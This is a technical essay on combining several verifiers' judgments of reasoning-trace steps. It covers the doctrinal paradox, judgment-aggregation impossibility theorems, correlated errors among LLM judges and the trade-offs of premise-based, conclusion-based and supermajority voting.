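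The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager used this case to illustrate what is now called the doctrinal paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the French mathematician Poisson seems to have pointed out a similar problem in 1837.

The same conflict can arise when several verifiers judge the steps of one trace. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) gives a three-condition example more extreme than the court case. The table applies it to three verifiers and three steps.

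| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Is the trace sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | No |
| Verifier 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| Verifier 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
| Majority | Right | Right | Right | No |

Every step passes by two votes to one, but all three verifiers reject the trace. Under premise-based voting, the panel votes on each step and accepts the trace if every step wins a majority, so it accepts this one. Under conclusion-based voting, each verifier first judges whether the whole trace is sound, and the panel votes only on those verdicts, so it rejects this one. The two procedures disagree even though both use majority voting and each verifier's judgments are consistent.

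A developer who runs one verifier three times on the same trace and gets varying answers also has a panel of three, and has to choose between the two procedures.

### Averaging before or after taking the minimum

The conflict also occurs with numerical scores. Suppose each verifier gives 0.1 to the step it objects to and 0.9 to the other two. A developer applying the weakest-link rule can average the three verifiers' scores for each step, then take the lowest average. Every step averages 0.63, so the trace scores 0.63. Alternatively, the developer can take each verifier's lowest score, which is always 0.1, and average those, so the trace scores 0.1. With a pass mark of 0.5, the trace passes under the first method and fails under the second.

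Averaging the verifiers first never gives the lower verdict. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the score that verifier *i* gives to step *j*, and let *m*ᵢ be the lowest score that verifier *i* gives to any step. Then *s*ᵢⱼ ≥ *m*ᵢ for every step. Averaging both sides over the verifiers shows that the average score of every step is at least the average of the *m*ᵢ. This includes the step with the lowest average, so

lowest step average ≥ average of the verifiers' lowest scores

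The two sides are equal only if some step gets the lowest score from every verifier. For example, if verifier 1 gives its lowest score, 0.1, to step 1 and the other two give 0.9 to every step, both orders give 0.63. The order matters when the verifiers' lowest scores fall on different steps.

The order makes no difference under the averaging rule, because the verdict is always the sum of all nine scores divided by nine. It also makes no difference under the final-step rule, which uses only the three scores for the last step. The order does matter under the geometric mean, as it does under the minimum, but the gap is smaller. In the three-step example, the geometric mean gives 0.63 if the developer averages the verifiers first and 0.43 if the developer combines the steps first.

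With the product rule, either order can give the higher verdict. In the same example, averaging first gives 0.25 and multiplying first gives 0.08. But if one verifier gives 0.9 to both steps of a two-step trace and another gives 0.1 to both, averaging first gives 0.25 and multiplying first gives 0.41. The higher figure makes sense if one verifier is right about the whole trace and nobody knows which.

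Averaging the verifiers' scores at each step before taking the minimum helps by reducing noise. In the earlier example of a sound twenty-step trace, every step deserved 0.80, but noise pulled the typical lowest score down to 0.61. With three verifiers whose errors are independent, averaging first raises the typical lowest score to 0.69. Taking each verifier's lowest score first and then averaging still typically gives 0.61, because all three minimums tend to be too low.

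### How often the two procedures disagree

List calculated how likely the paradox is for groups of different sizes. Two conditions allow four combinations of opinion. If every judge is equally likely to hold any of the four, the paradox occurs 9% of the time with three judges, and the figure approaches 25% as the group grows.

In a large group, a small change in the judges' tendencies can greatly change how often the paradox occurs. Suppose each judge has a 49% chance of accepting both conditions, a 20% chance of accepting only the first and a 20% chance of accepting only the second. With 1,001 judges, the paradox occurs 74% of the time. If the chance of accepting both rises to 51% and the other two chances stay at 20%, it occurs 26% of the time.

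List's results on accuracy are more useful for verifiers. Suppose all *k* steps of a trace are sound, and the verifiers judge every step independently, with the same accuracy of more than 50%. As the panel grows, the probability of the paradox approaches 100% if that accuracy is below the *k*-th root of 0.5, and zero if it is above. At that threshold, a verifier has a 50% chance of accepting the whole trace. Below it, most verifiers reject the trace even though most of them accept each step.

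| Steps in a sound trace | Accuracy per step above which the paradox dies out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7% |
| 5 | 87.1% |
| 20 | 96.6% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

If the trace contains a bad step and each verifier is more than 50% accurate, the probability of the paradox approaches zero as the panel grows, because the majority will almost certainly reject that step. The choice of procedure therefore matters most for long traces with no bad steps.

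There is some evidence of similar patterns in real votes. List cites a study of a 1990 referendum in California, in which voters decided on three related environmental propositions. Fewer than 6% of the voters sampled supported the combination of results that won.

In List's model, all judges have the same tendencies. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, let the tendencies differ from judge to judge, with votes still varying independently around them. They calculated the probability of the paradox in the most and least favorable cases. They proved that, under mild conditions, as the number of judges *n* grows, either the paradox is impossible or its probability shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, or does not shrink to zero.

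The 1/√*n* case requires a conclusion that depends on a single premise, so it can't occur for a trace whose soundness depends on several steps. For such a trace, the paradox either quickly disappears as the panel grows or can persist however large the panel gets. In one of Liu and Xia's examples with two conditions, each judge has either a 64% or a 70% chance of accepting both, and the probability of the paradox shrinks exponentially. In another, that chance is 25% or 32%, and the paradox persists.

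### Which procedure is right more often

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic argument for majority voting. If voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more than 50% likely to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right.

Premise-based voting applies this theorem to each step, while conclusion-based voting applies it to the whole trace. A useful verifier should be right about a step more than half the time, but it may not be right about a whole trace that often. A verifier that is right about 90% of steps accepts a sound five-step trace 59% of the time and a sound ten-step one only 35% of the time. With ten steps, adding such verifiers to a conclusion-based panel makes it less likely to accept a sound trace.

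Consider three independent verifiers that are each 90% accurate per step, and a sound trace of five steps. At least two of the three are right about a given step with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Premise-based voting accepts the trace if this happens for all five steps, which has a probability of 0.972⁵, or 0.87. For conclusion-based voting to accept it, at least two verifiers must each accept all five steps. One verifier does so with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and at least two of three do so with probability

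0.59³ + 3 × 0.59² × 0.41 = 0.63

The same method gives the chance that a trace with one bad step passes.

| | One verifier | Premise-based, three verifiers | Conclusion-based, three verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound trace accepted | 59% | 87% | 63% |
| Trace with one bad step accepted | 6.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

Premise-based voting accepts every trace that conclusion-based voting accepts, because two verifiers that accept every step form a majority on each one. The paradox therefore occurs in 23% of sound traces, which is the difference between the two methods' acceptance rates (87% and 63%) calculated before rounding. Conclusion-based voting accepts half as many bad traces as premise-based voting, but it rejects almost three times as many sound ones.

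The gap is much larger in long traces. The next table gives the share of sound traces accepted when each verifier has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a step. Like the figures above, these are calculated from the assumptions, not measured in experiments.

| Steps | One verifier | Premise-based, three verifiers | Conclusion-based, three verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 99% | 97% |
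| 20 | 67% | 98% | 74% |
| 100 | 13% | 89% | 5% |

Premise-based voting would greatly reduce the weakest-link rule's false alarms, because two verifiers would have to flag the same sound step. Conclusion-based voting makes the problem worse at a hundred steps, because each verifier is likely to have flagged at least one.

In *The doctrinal paradox*, Alabert and Farré (2018) compared the procedures for two conditions by their rates of false acceptance and false rejection. They assumed that the judges are independent and equally accurate, with accuracy above 50%. If the two kinds of error count equally, premise-based voting is better for every panel with an odd number of judges, from three up.

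Conclusion-based voting can be the better rule if false acceptances are worse than false rejections. For three judges with 90% accuracy, it is better when a false acceptance is more than nine times as bad as a false rejection. In the five-step example, the threshold is about 18 times. Someone who checks proofs for safety-critical software might well weigh the errors that way. The case for conclusion-based voting is also stronger if most of the traces are unsound to begin with.

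Alabert and Farré also propose a compromise, which accepts the conclusion if more judges accept every condition than reject any single one. Suppose seven verifiers judge a two-step trace. Three accept both steps, two reject only the first and two reject only the second. Premise-based voting accepts the trace because each step passes by five votes to two, while conclusion-based voting rejects it by four votes to three. The compromise accepts it because three verifiers accept both steps and only two reject each step. When both kinds of error are weighted equally, the compromise does better than conclusion-based voting but worse than premise-based voting. In panels of three or five judges, it is identical to conclusion-based voting.

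We can use the same probabilities to decide which verdict is right in the three-step example that opened this section. Suppose each step had a 90% chance of being sound before the vote, and the verifiers are independent and 90% accurate. A sound step gets a two-to-one vote in its favor 24.3% of the time, and an unsound one 2.7% of the time. After such a vote, the step has a 98.8% chance of being sound. The chance that all three steps are sound rises from 73% before the vote to 96% after it, even though every verifier rejected the trace. On these assumptions, accepting the trace, as premise-based voting does, is the right verdict.

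This depends on the verifiers being interchangeable. Suppose verifier 1 is good at checking arithmetic, verifier 2 at checking whether a theorem applies, and verifier 3 at checking quotations from the question. If each objects to a step within its own specialty, the other two verifiers' approval of that step carries little information, and all three objections could be right. With specialists, the relevant verifier's vote on each step should count for more than it does in a plain majority.

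### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A panel can correctly reject a trace without finding what is wrong with it. For example, two verifiers might both miss an error in step 2 but reject the trace because one wrongly flags step 1 and the other wrongly flags step 4. Under conclusion-based voting, their votes still produce the correct verdict.

Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose work List extends, distinguish reaching the right verdict for the right reasons from reaching it for any reason. Premise-based voting is always at least as good as conclusion-based voting at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. If any reason will do, conclusion-based voting can do better when at least one condition is false, because it rejects more often.

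In the five-step example with one bad step, premise-based voting rejects the trace 97.5% of the time. In 86.8% of cases it rejects only the bad step, in 10.4% it rejects the bad step and also a sound one, and in 0.3% it rejects the trace only because of a false alarm. Conclusion-based voting rejects the trace 98.8% of the time, but at least two verifiers each flag only the bad step in just 63.4% of cases.

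If the panel's only task is to keep unsound traces away from users, its reasons for rejecting a trace may not matter. They do matter if a model then tries to repair the rejected step, or if a developer uses the panel's votes as labels to train a process reward model. Rejecting an unsound trace because of two unrelated false alarms would label the trace correctly but mislabel its steps.

### When verifiers share their errors

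All these calculations assume that verifiers make mistakes independently, but language-model judges often don't. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, attribute this dependence to shared training data, similar architectures, reused prompts and shared failure modes.

They also prove that adding judges doesn't always help. In one case they construct, each judge is better than chance, but for one of the two possible labels the judges tend to vote as a bloc, sometimes for the wrong answer. A method that assumes the judges are independent treats the near-unanimous vote as overwhelming evidence, so it keeps making mistakes at a fixed rate however many judges there are. The best possible method makes almost none, because it identifies the label from how strongly the judges agree, rather than from which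 answer they favor.

One way to measure the loss is to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, cites a study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones. In Shu's own main experiment, seven judges decided whether 3,241 computer programs were correct, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.28. By the formula, they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 3.6.

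Suppose the three verifiers in the five-step example are still 90% accurate, but they all give the same judgment on a random 30% of steps, so their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

| Correlation of errors | Sound trace accepted, premise-based | Sound trace accepted, conclusion-based | One bad step accepted, premise-based | One bad step accepted, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 63% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
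| 0.3 | 78% | 65% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

Shared errors hurt premise-based voting more because it benefits more when verifiers err independently. At an error correlation of 0.3, it still accepts clearly more of the sound traces, while conclusion-based voting loses most of its advantage in stopping bad ones. At a correlation of 1, the panel is no better than a single verifier, and the paradox can't occur.

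A different kind of dependence also makes the paradox rarer. List points out that the two procedures always agree if each judge is either right about every condition or wrong about every condition. A verifier could come close to this by misreading the question and then misjudging most of the steps.

#### Repeated votes from one verifier

Shared errors are most obviously a problem when the panel is one verifier sampled repeatedly. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested this with research reports and records of coding agents' work. Human annotators had decided whether each output met a particular criterion. Taking the majority of a model's repeated judgments made its verdicts more accurate, especially for coding, but most of the gain came within the first three to five votes. More votes could not correct mistakes the model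 made consistently.

Majority voting reduces a verifier's random mistakes but reinforces its systematic ones. Suppose a verifier is right 95% of the time on nine steps out of ten, but only 30% of the time on the tenth because of a systematic error. A single vote is right 88.5% of the time on average. With three or five votes, the majority is right 91.5% of the time. With a very large number of votes, this falls to 90%, because the majority is almost always right about the nine steps and almost always wrong about the tenth.

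Using different models should help more. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of three of the best judges, Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The average overlap was 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding, which they describe as surprisingly low. But if overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with similar accuracy would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. A mixed panel can therefore correct many of its members' mistakes, but fewer than if their errors were independent, as the jury theorem assumes.

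#### Adding a different kind of evidence

Shu tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running some of a program's tests. In a panel of seven, one changed vote can reverse the majority only if the original vote was four to three, which it was for 16% of the programs. Replacing the vote of a judge on the majority side in those cases raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. The tests alone were more accurate, at 87.6%, but they had an advantage because they were part of the full set used to determine whether a program was correct.

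Even a large majority of the judges could be wrong. Of the panel's 569 original errors, 370 were decided by at least five votes to two, so replacing one judge could not have corrected them.

The arithmetic suggests spending extra checks on the steps of a reasoning trace that pass or fail by one vote. In the three-step example, every step passed by one vote, so changing a single vote from "right" to "wrong" would make premise-based voting reject the trace. Conclusion-based voting would still reject the trace if any single vote changed.

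#### Outvoting the judge who noticed

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) provides evidence on the opposite risk, that a majority will overrule a judge who has noticed a problem. Three language models judged whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. Of the 150 claims labelled "conflicting" in the dataset, the majority chose "supports" or "refutes" for 28.

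Of the 27 errors for which Xu had complete votes, all three judges made the same mistake in 14, and two judges outvoted a third that had declined to take a side in the other 13. A more capable panel would not necessarily avoid the problem, since four newer models tested individually made this kind of error on 21% to 48% of the same claims.

These were votes on single claims, so they resemble votes on one step. If one of three verifiers flags a bad step and the other two accept the whole trace, premise-based and conclusion-based voting both accept the trace. Conclusion-based voting rejects it only if a second verifier also rejects it, perhaps by wrongly flagging a different step.

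Xu also tried letting any one judge block a "supports" or "refutes" verdict by answering "conflicting". This reduced the error rate on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, but accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 67%. Such a veto would do much more harm on a long trace, where each verifier could block the verdict at every step. If three verifiers each have an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a step, a panel that gives each of them a veto accepts only 0.2% of sound hundred-step traces.

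## What the impossibility theorems rule out and the ways around them

A panel of verifiers that votes by majority on each step and on the whole trace can pass every step and still fail the trace. In 2002, Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that any voting rule that always gives consistent verdicts on the steps and the trace has to give up some other feature of majority voting. Their theorem and its successors are about courts and committees. Applying them to verifiers is an extrapolation that treats the steps as the legal conditions and "the trace is sound" as the verdict on liability.

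### Four conditions that no rule can meet

The agenda, or set of propositions that the panel decides, contains "step 1 is right", "step 2 is right", "the trace is sound" and the denial of each. All the verifiers agree that the trace is sound exactly when both steps are right. According to the review by List (2009), *The theory of judgment aggregation*, no voting rule on such an agenda meets all four of these conditions:

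| Condition | What it requires of a panel of verifiers |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of votes, provided that each verifier judges everything on the agenda and does so consistently |
| Collective rationality | The panel also decides everything on the agenda, and passes the trace exactly when it passes both steps |
| Anonymity | The result stays the same if two verifiers swap their votes |
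| Systematicity | The verdict on a claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and every claim needs the same support, including denials such as "step 1 is wrong" |

Majority voting with an odd number of verifiers meets all of these except the consistency part of collective rationality.

Systematicity combines independence and neutrality. Independence means that votes on one claim don't affect the verdict on another. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, showed that without independence, someone could reverse the panel's verdict on a step by adding other questions to the agenda or removing them. Neutrality, the equal treatment of all claims, is harder to defend, because a developer might reasonably want to require more votes to pass a step than to fail it.

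### The proof for three verifiers

Three verifiers judge a trace with two steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier 1 | Right | Right | Sound |
| Verifier 2 | Right | Wrong | Unsound |
| Verifier 3 | Wrong | Right | Unsound |

Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for a claim matters, and the same numbers win for every claim. Three claims have exactly two votes each: "step 1 is right", "step 2 is right" and "the trace is unsound". There are two possibilities:

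- If two votes are enough, the panel accepts all three claims. It passes both steps and fails the trace.
- If two votes are not enough, the panel accepts none of the three. Since it has to decide everything, it must accept their denials, which have one vote each. It fails both steps and passes the trace.

Both results are inconsistent, so no rule works. The theorem holds without the assumption that more votes are better, so it applies even to absurd rules under which one vote beats two.

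Larger panels have the same problem. With five verifiers, suppose two accept both steps, one accepts only step 1, one accepts only step 2 and one accepts neither. The same three claims then have three votes each, so the same argument applies. A similar split exists for every larger odd number. The contradiction is easier to reach with an even number of verifiers, because "step 1 is right" and "step 1 is wrong" can get equal support, and a systematic rule would have to accept both or neither. Longer traces don't help either, since the verifiers could disagree about only two of the steps.

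### Dictators and vetoes

If a panel gives up anonymity but keeps the other three conditions, the only rule left is a dictatorship, in which the panel always adopts the judgments of one particular verifier. Later theorems also drop neutrality, but they keep independence and add unanimity preservation, which requires the panel to accept any claim that all its members accept. In *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, Dokow and Holzman (2010) proved that these weaker requirements still allow only dictatorships if the agenda meets two conditions, and that other rules exist if it doesn't. Franz Dietrich and List had also proved that the two conditions are enough to force dictatorship.

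The main condition is that the agenda is totally blocked, or path-connected, meaning that every claim leads to every other through a chain of inferences, each of which may use further claims from the agenda. The other condition is that the links between the claims aren't all parity constraints, such as a requirement that an even number of claims be true. If they all were, a panel could escape the impossibility by accepting a claim whenever an odd number of verifiers accept it. Dokow and Holzman call this escape narrow and unattractive.

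In the proof, a group of verifiers is decisive for a claim if the panel accepts the claim when everyone in the group accepts it and everyone else rejects it. Suppose claim A implies claim B, given some further claims that all the verifiers accept. If one group accepts A and B and everyone else rejects both, a panel that accepts A must also accept B, so any group that is decisive for A is decisive for B. When chains of inference connect all the claims, the same groups are decisive for every claim. If two groups are decisive, so is the group of verifiers who belong to both. Because the panel must accept each claim or its denial, repeatedly taking these overlaps eventually leaves a single verifier, who is the dictator.

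An agenda of steps and one verdict on the trace does not meet the main condition, because rejecting a step or the trace never leads to accepting anything. Accepting one claim can lead to rejecting another. For example, if step 1 of a two-step trace is right and the trace is unsound, step 2 must be wrong. Dokow and Holzman show that the court case does not force dictatorship under independence and unanimity preservation, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the agendas that do.

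The remaining rule gives every verifier a veto. The panel passes a step or the whole trace only if all its members do. Its verdicts are always consistent, because all members accept the trace exactly when all of them accept every step. The rule avoids List and Pettit's theorem by breaking neutrality, since one vote can fail a step but passing it takes every vote. Dokow and Holzman report that every other rule for this agenda gives vetoes to some of the verifiers and ignores the rest. A panel that must satisfy independence and unanimity preservation therefore has either one dictator or several members with vetoes. Such vetoes block nearly all sound traces once the traces are long, as the earlier calculation for a hundred steps showed.

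#### Agendas on which vetoes fail

Small changes to what counts as a sound trace can make even vetoes inconsistent. Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, studied agendas in which a verdict depends on several logically independent conditions. Besides the independence requirement on aggregation, they assumed that extra support for a claim never hurts it. Vetoes are consistent if the verdict requires all the conditions to hold, but if it requires condition *a* and at least one of *b* and *c*, only dictatorships are consistent.

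That second pattern fits a trace that sets up a problem and then derives the answer in two separate ways. Suppose two verifiers accept the setup, but one accepts only the first derivation and the other only the second. Both judge the trace sound because each accepts one derivation. If either verifier can veto, the panel passes the trace but fails both derivations.

Nehring and Puppe also have an example that comes close to comparing the weakest-link rule with averaging. A university department grades job candidates on research and teaching, and its members vote on claims such as "this candidate deserves at least 7 points for research". If the department hires anyone with at least 7 points in both subjects, vetoes give consistent results, but if the department hires anyone whose points total at least 10, only a dictatorship gives consistent results. Suppose some members give a candidate 4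 points for research and 6 for teaching, while the others give 6 and 4. Every member's total is 10, enough to hire, but the members unanimously agree on only 4 points in each subject, a total of 8.

If we replace subjects with steps, requiring 7 points in both is a weakest-link rule, and requiring a total of 10 is an averaging rule with a pass mark of 5. A panel that votes separately on each step's grade can therefore use the weakest-link rule without a dictator, but not the averaging rule. The theorem doesn't apply to a panel that averages its members' numbers instead of voting on grades, because averaging doesn't meet the independence condition.

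Dictatorship also returns if the verifiers vote on what makes a trace sound. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, compares a court that takes the law for granted with one that votes on both the law and the facts. Only the second court's agenda is path-connected. The verifiers would resemble that court if they voted on the rule that a trace is sound exactly when all its steps are right, perhaps because some of them would excuse mistakes that the model corrects. A developer can avoid this by fixing the definition of soundness in advance.

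Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, later proved a dictatorship theorem for judgments about what must or may be true. The theorem covers particular logical structures, so it doesn't apply to every panel that uses "must" or "may", but replacing "right" with "possibly right" is not a reliable way to avoid impossibility.

### What carries over to step scores

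A single verifier is a dictatorship in the sense of these theorems, but that isn't a problem. If it derives its verdict on the trace from its verdicts on the steps, the two always agree. The theorems apply when a developer combines the judgments of several verifiers, or several differing judgments from one verifier, and needs consistent verdicts on both the steps and the trace, not just one of them.

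The theorems also assume that each member of the panel is consistent. A language model that separately judges the steps and the trace may contradict itself before any voting, which is why Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues withhold the reward from a verifier that contradicts itself.

Some panels never reach inconsistent majority verdicts. List describes one such case, unidimensional alignment, in which the judges can be ordered so that the supporters of each claim are all on one side of its opponents. Three verifiers that apply pass marks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to the same step scores would meet this condition. A step that passes at one mark also passes at any lower mark, so the majority always agrees with the 0.5 verifier. The panel's verdicts are consistent, but that verifier alone would give the same ones.

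#### Averaging probabilities

The theorems about yes-or-no votes do not cover every rule for numerical scores. List reports that weighted averaging of probabilities satisfies close equivalents of all the conditions, including anonymity if the weights are equal. If each verifier's probabilities are coherent (obey the laws of probability), so are the averages. McConway proved in 1981 that, on a sufficiently rich set of propositions, weighted averaging is the only method that treats each proposition independently, preserves unanimity and always gives coherent results.

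This result applies only if each verifier gives a probability for the whole trace as well as for its steps. The table shows three verifiers that each treat errors in the two steps as independent.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Verifier 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Verifier 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The averages are coherent, but the product of the averaged step scores is 0.40, not 0.33, because averaging doesn't preserve the assumption that errors are independent. A developer who averages the step scores and then multiplies them is therefore using a different method, to which the guarantee doesn't apply.

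Applying a pass mark brings the original problem back. With a mark of 0.5, both steps pass but the trace fails. As in the preface paradox, the probabilities are consistent with each other, and the conflict appears when the developer turns them into yes-or-no verdicts.

The guarantee also requires the scores to be probabilities of the right events. Value estimates are all about the final answer, so averaging them can't give the probability that the steps are right. Nehring and Puppe point out that an average can disagree with a majority vote even for a single step. If three verifiers score a step 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.57, so the step passes at a threshold of 0.5 even though two of the verifiers would fail it.

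### Five ways around the theorem

Every design must violate at least one of the four conditions. The table compares five designs against plain majority voting on the earlier seven-verifier example, in which each step passes by five votes to two but the trace fails by four to three.

| Design | Step 1 | Step 2 | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on everything | Right | Right | Unsound (inconsistent) |
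| Derive the trace verdict from the steps | Right | Right | Sound |
| Vote only on the trace | No verdict | No verdict | Unsound |
| Fixed order: trace, step 1, step 2 | Right | Wrong | Unsound |
| Nearest consistent judgment | Right | Right | Sound |
| Supermajority of more than two-thirds | Right | Right | Undecided |

#### Voting on the steps or on the trace

Premise-based voting derives the verdict on the trace from the votes on the steps, so it gives up independence for the trace. Dietrich proved that this method is consistent if the premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of them could be true.

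The steps of a trace are often logically connected. Suppose a trace has the steps "*x* is greater than *y*", "*y* is greater than *z*" and "*x* is greater than *z*". One verifier accepts all three, another accepts only the first and another only the second. Each verifier is consistent, but the majority accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, which follows from them. A developer can prevent this by asking the verifiers whether each step *follows* from the earlier ones, instead of whether it is true. A verifier can then reject the second step and still accept the inference in the third.

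Another drawback is that, with three or more steps, the panel may pass a trace that every verifier rejects, as in the earlier three-step example. If every verifier rejects at least one of *k* steps, at least one step is approved by no more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the verifiers. Requiring a larger share than that for every step would prevent the panel from passing such a trace, but with twenty steps, each step would need approval from more than 95% of the verifiers.

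Conclusion-based voting, in which the panel votes only on the trace as a whole, gives up completeness. The panel can't contradict itself because it reaches no verdict on individual steps, but this also means its vote doesn't help repair or label them.

#### A fixed order of priority

A panel can also vote on the claims in a fixed order and skip any vote whose result already follows from earlier decisions. Voting on the steps first is the same as premise-based voting. If the seven verifiers vote on the whole trace first, they reject it and then accept step 1. The panel must then reject step 2, even though five of the seven accepted it.

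The order determines which step fails. If step 2 came before step 1, the panel would fail step 1 instead. When the trace comes first and the steps follow in their written order, any conflict of this kind makes the last step fail. Labels produced this way would tend to place errors too late, a serious flaw if the purpose is to find the first mistake. List also notes that whoever sets the order can influence the result.

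The method is at least easy to run. Nagai and Ono developed efficient algorithms for a procedure of this type. The bottleneck is checking whether a new decision is consistent with the earlier ones, which is trivial for steps with a single verdict.

#### The nearest consistent judgment

Distance-based rules take all the votes together and choose the consistent set of verdicts that disagrees with the fewest of them. In the seven-verifier example, passing both steps and the trace disagrees with eight votes, two on each step and four on the trace. Failing the trace and one of the steps disagrees with ten, and failing everything disagrees with thirteen. The panel therefore passes the trace.

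This method is simple when each step has a single verdict. Majority voting can then be inconsistent only by passing every step and failing the trace. The smallest repair is to overturn the closest of these votes, which in the example is the four-to-three vote on the trace. If the closest vote had been on a step, the panel would have failed that step along with the trace. This would put the blame on the most disputed step, which is a more plausible place for an error than the last step.

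When ties count against the trace, this is the same as Alabert and Farré's compromise between premise-based and conclusion-based voting.

Ties are common in small panels. In the three-verifier proof, passing everything disagrees with four votes, and so does failing the trace and just one of the two steps. The rule then needs a tie-breaker. The rule also violates independence, which makes it easier for a verifier to change the result by voting insincerely.

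#### Supermajorities

The last design keeps independence but lets the panel leave claims undecided. The panel accepts a claim, or its denial, only if the share of verifiers that agree is above a high threshold. For a trace with *k* steps, a threshold of *k*/(*k* + 1) guarantees that the panel's verdicts are consistent.

To see why, suppose the panel accepted all *k* steps and also accepted that the trace is unsound. More than *k*/(*k* + 1) of the verifiers support each of these *k* + 1 claims, so fewer than 1/(*k* + 1) reject it. The *k* + 1 rejecting shares add up to less than 1, so at least one verifier rejected none of the claims. That verifier accepted every step and also called the trace unsound, which is impossible because each verifier is consistent. The only other possible contradiction is passing the trace while failing one of its steps. A threshold above one-half prevents that,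 since two majorities always share a member.

| Steps | Share of votes must be above | Smallest panel that can overrule one dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 4 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 22 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 102 |

For a twenty-step trace, any panel of up to 21 verifiers has to be unanimous to decide a step. A single dissenter leaves the step undecided, rather than failing it as under the veto rule.

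Many claims would stay undecided. If three verifiers each judge a step correctly 90% of the time, independently, they disagree on 27% of steps, or between five and six steps in a trace of twenty. Verdicts on whole traces are harder to reach, even with more accurate verifiers. If each verifier judges 98% of steps correctly, a panel of three would pass 30% of sound twenty-step traces, wrongly fail 4% and reach no verdict on 67%. Adding verifiers makes this worse. Each verifier accepts a sound twenty-step trace only 67% of the time, so a panel of 22 would almost never reach the 21 votes needed to pass it.

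The panel can also accept every step without accepting the trace. In the seven-verifier example, each step gets 71% of the votes, which is above the two-thirds threshold, but 57% of the verifiers consider the trace unsound and 43% consider it sound, so neither verdict reaches the threshold. A natural fix is to let the panel draw the conclusion from the accepted steps, but that gives up independence, as premise-based voting does. Supermajorities therefore suit a developer who would rather have no verdict than a contradictory one, and who can send undecided steps to a person or a stronger verifier.

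### Loosening the link between steps and trace

Another option is to change the agenda instead of the voting rule. Grandi (2018) proved in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* that majority voting is always consistent if the constraints on the agenda reduce to "either-or" statements with at most two parts, and can be inconsistent otherwise.

The usual definition of a sound trace contains two kinds of constraint. The first is that if the trace is sound, each step must be right. Each constraint of this kind involves only two claims, one about the trace and one about a single step. The second is that if all the steps are right, the trace must be sound. This constraint connects all *k* steps with the trace, so it involves at least three claims when there are two or more steps. Majority voting can violate only the second kind.

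A developer could drop that constraint, so that a trace still needs correct steps to pass but can also fail for other reasons, such as omitting a case or answering the wrong question. Majority votes on the steps and on the trace are then always consistent. For example, the seven verifiers could pass both steps and fail the trace without contradiction.

Consistency is easy to achieve here because the panel can now fail a trace without giving a reason. If the four verifiers who rejected the trace did so only because they marked a step as wrong, the panel has rejected it without upholding any of their objections. The developer could also have the verifiers vote on the additional requirements, which would show what was wrong with the trace. But if the trace then had to pass whenever it met all of these requirements, the original constraint would apply again, to a larger set of claims.

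## Strategic judges and authors who choose the steps

So far we have assumed that every panel member votes honestly. But a judge who cares about the result may be able to get one it prefers by misreporting a judgment. The model that writes a trace can also change the result, because it chooses the steps that the judges vote on.

### Voting against a premise one believes

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) studied dishonest voting using the example of a university committee that grants a candidate tenure only if it finds them good at both teaching and research.

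| | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |

Under premise-based voting, teaching and research each pass by two votes to one, so the candidate gets tenure. Member 3 wants the committee to refuse tenure. If member 3 votes against research, despite believing the candidate is good at it, research fails and the committee refuses tenure. Member 2 could get the same result by voting against teaching. Under conclusion-based voting, neither has a reason to lie, because an honest vote against tenure is the most they can do to stop it.

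### Opportunity and incentive

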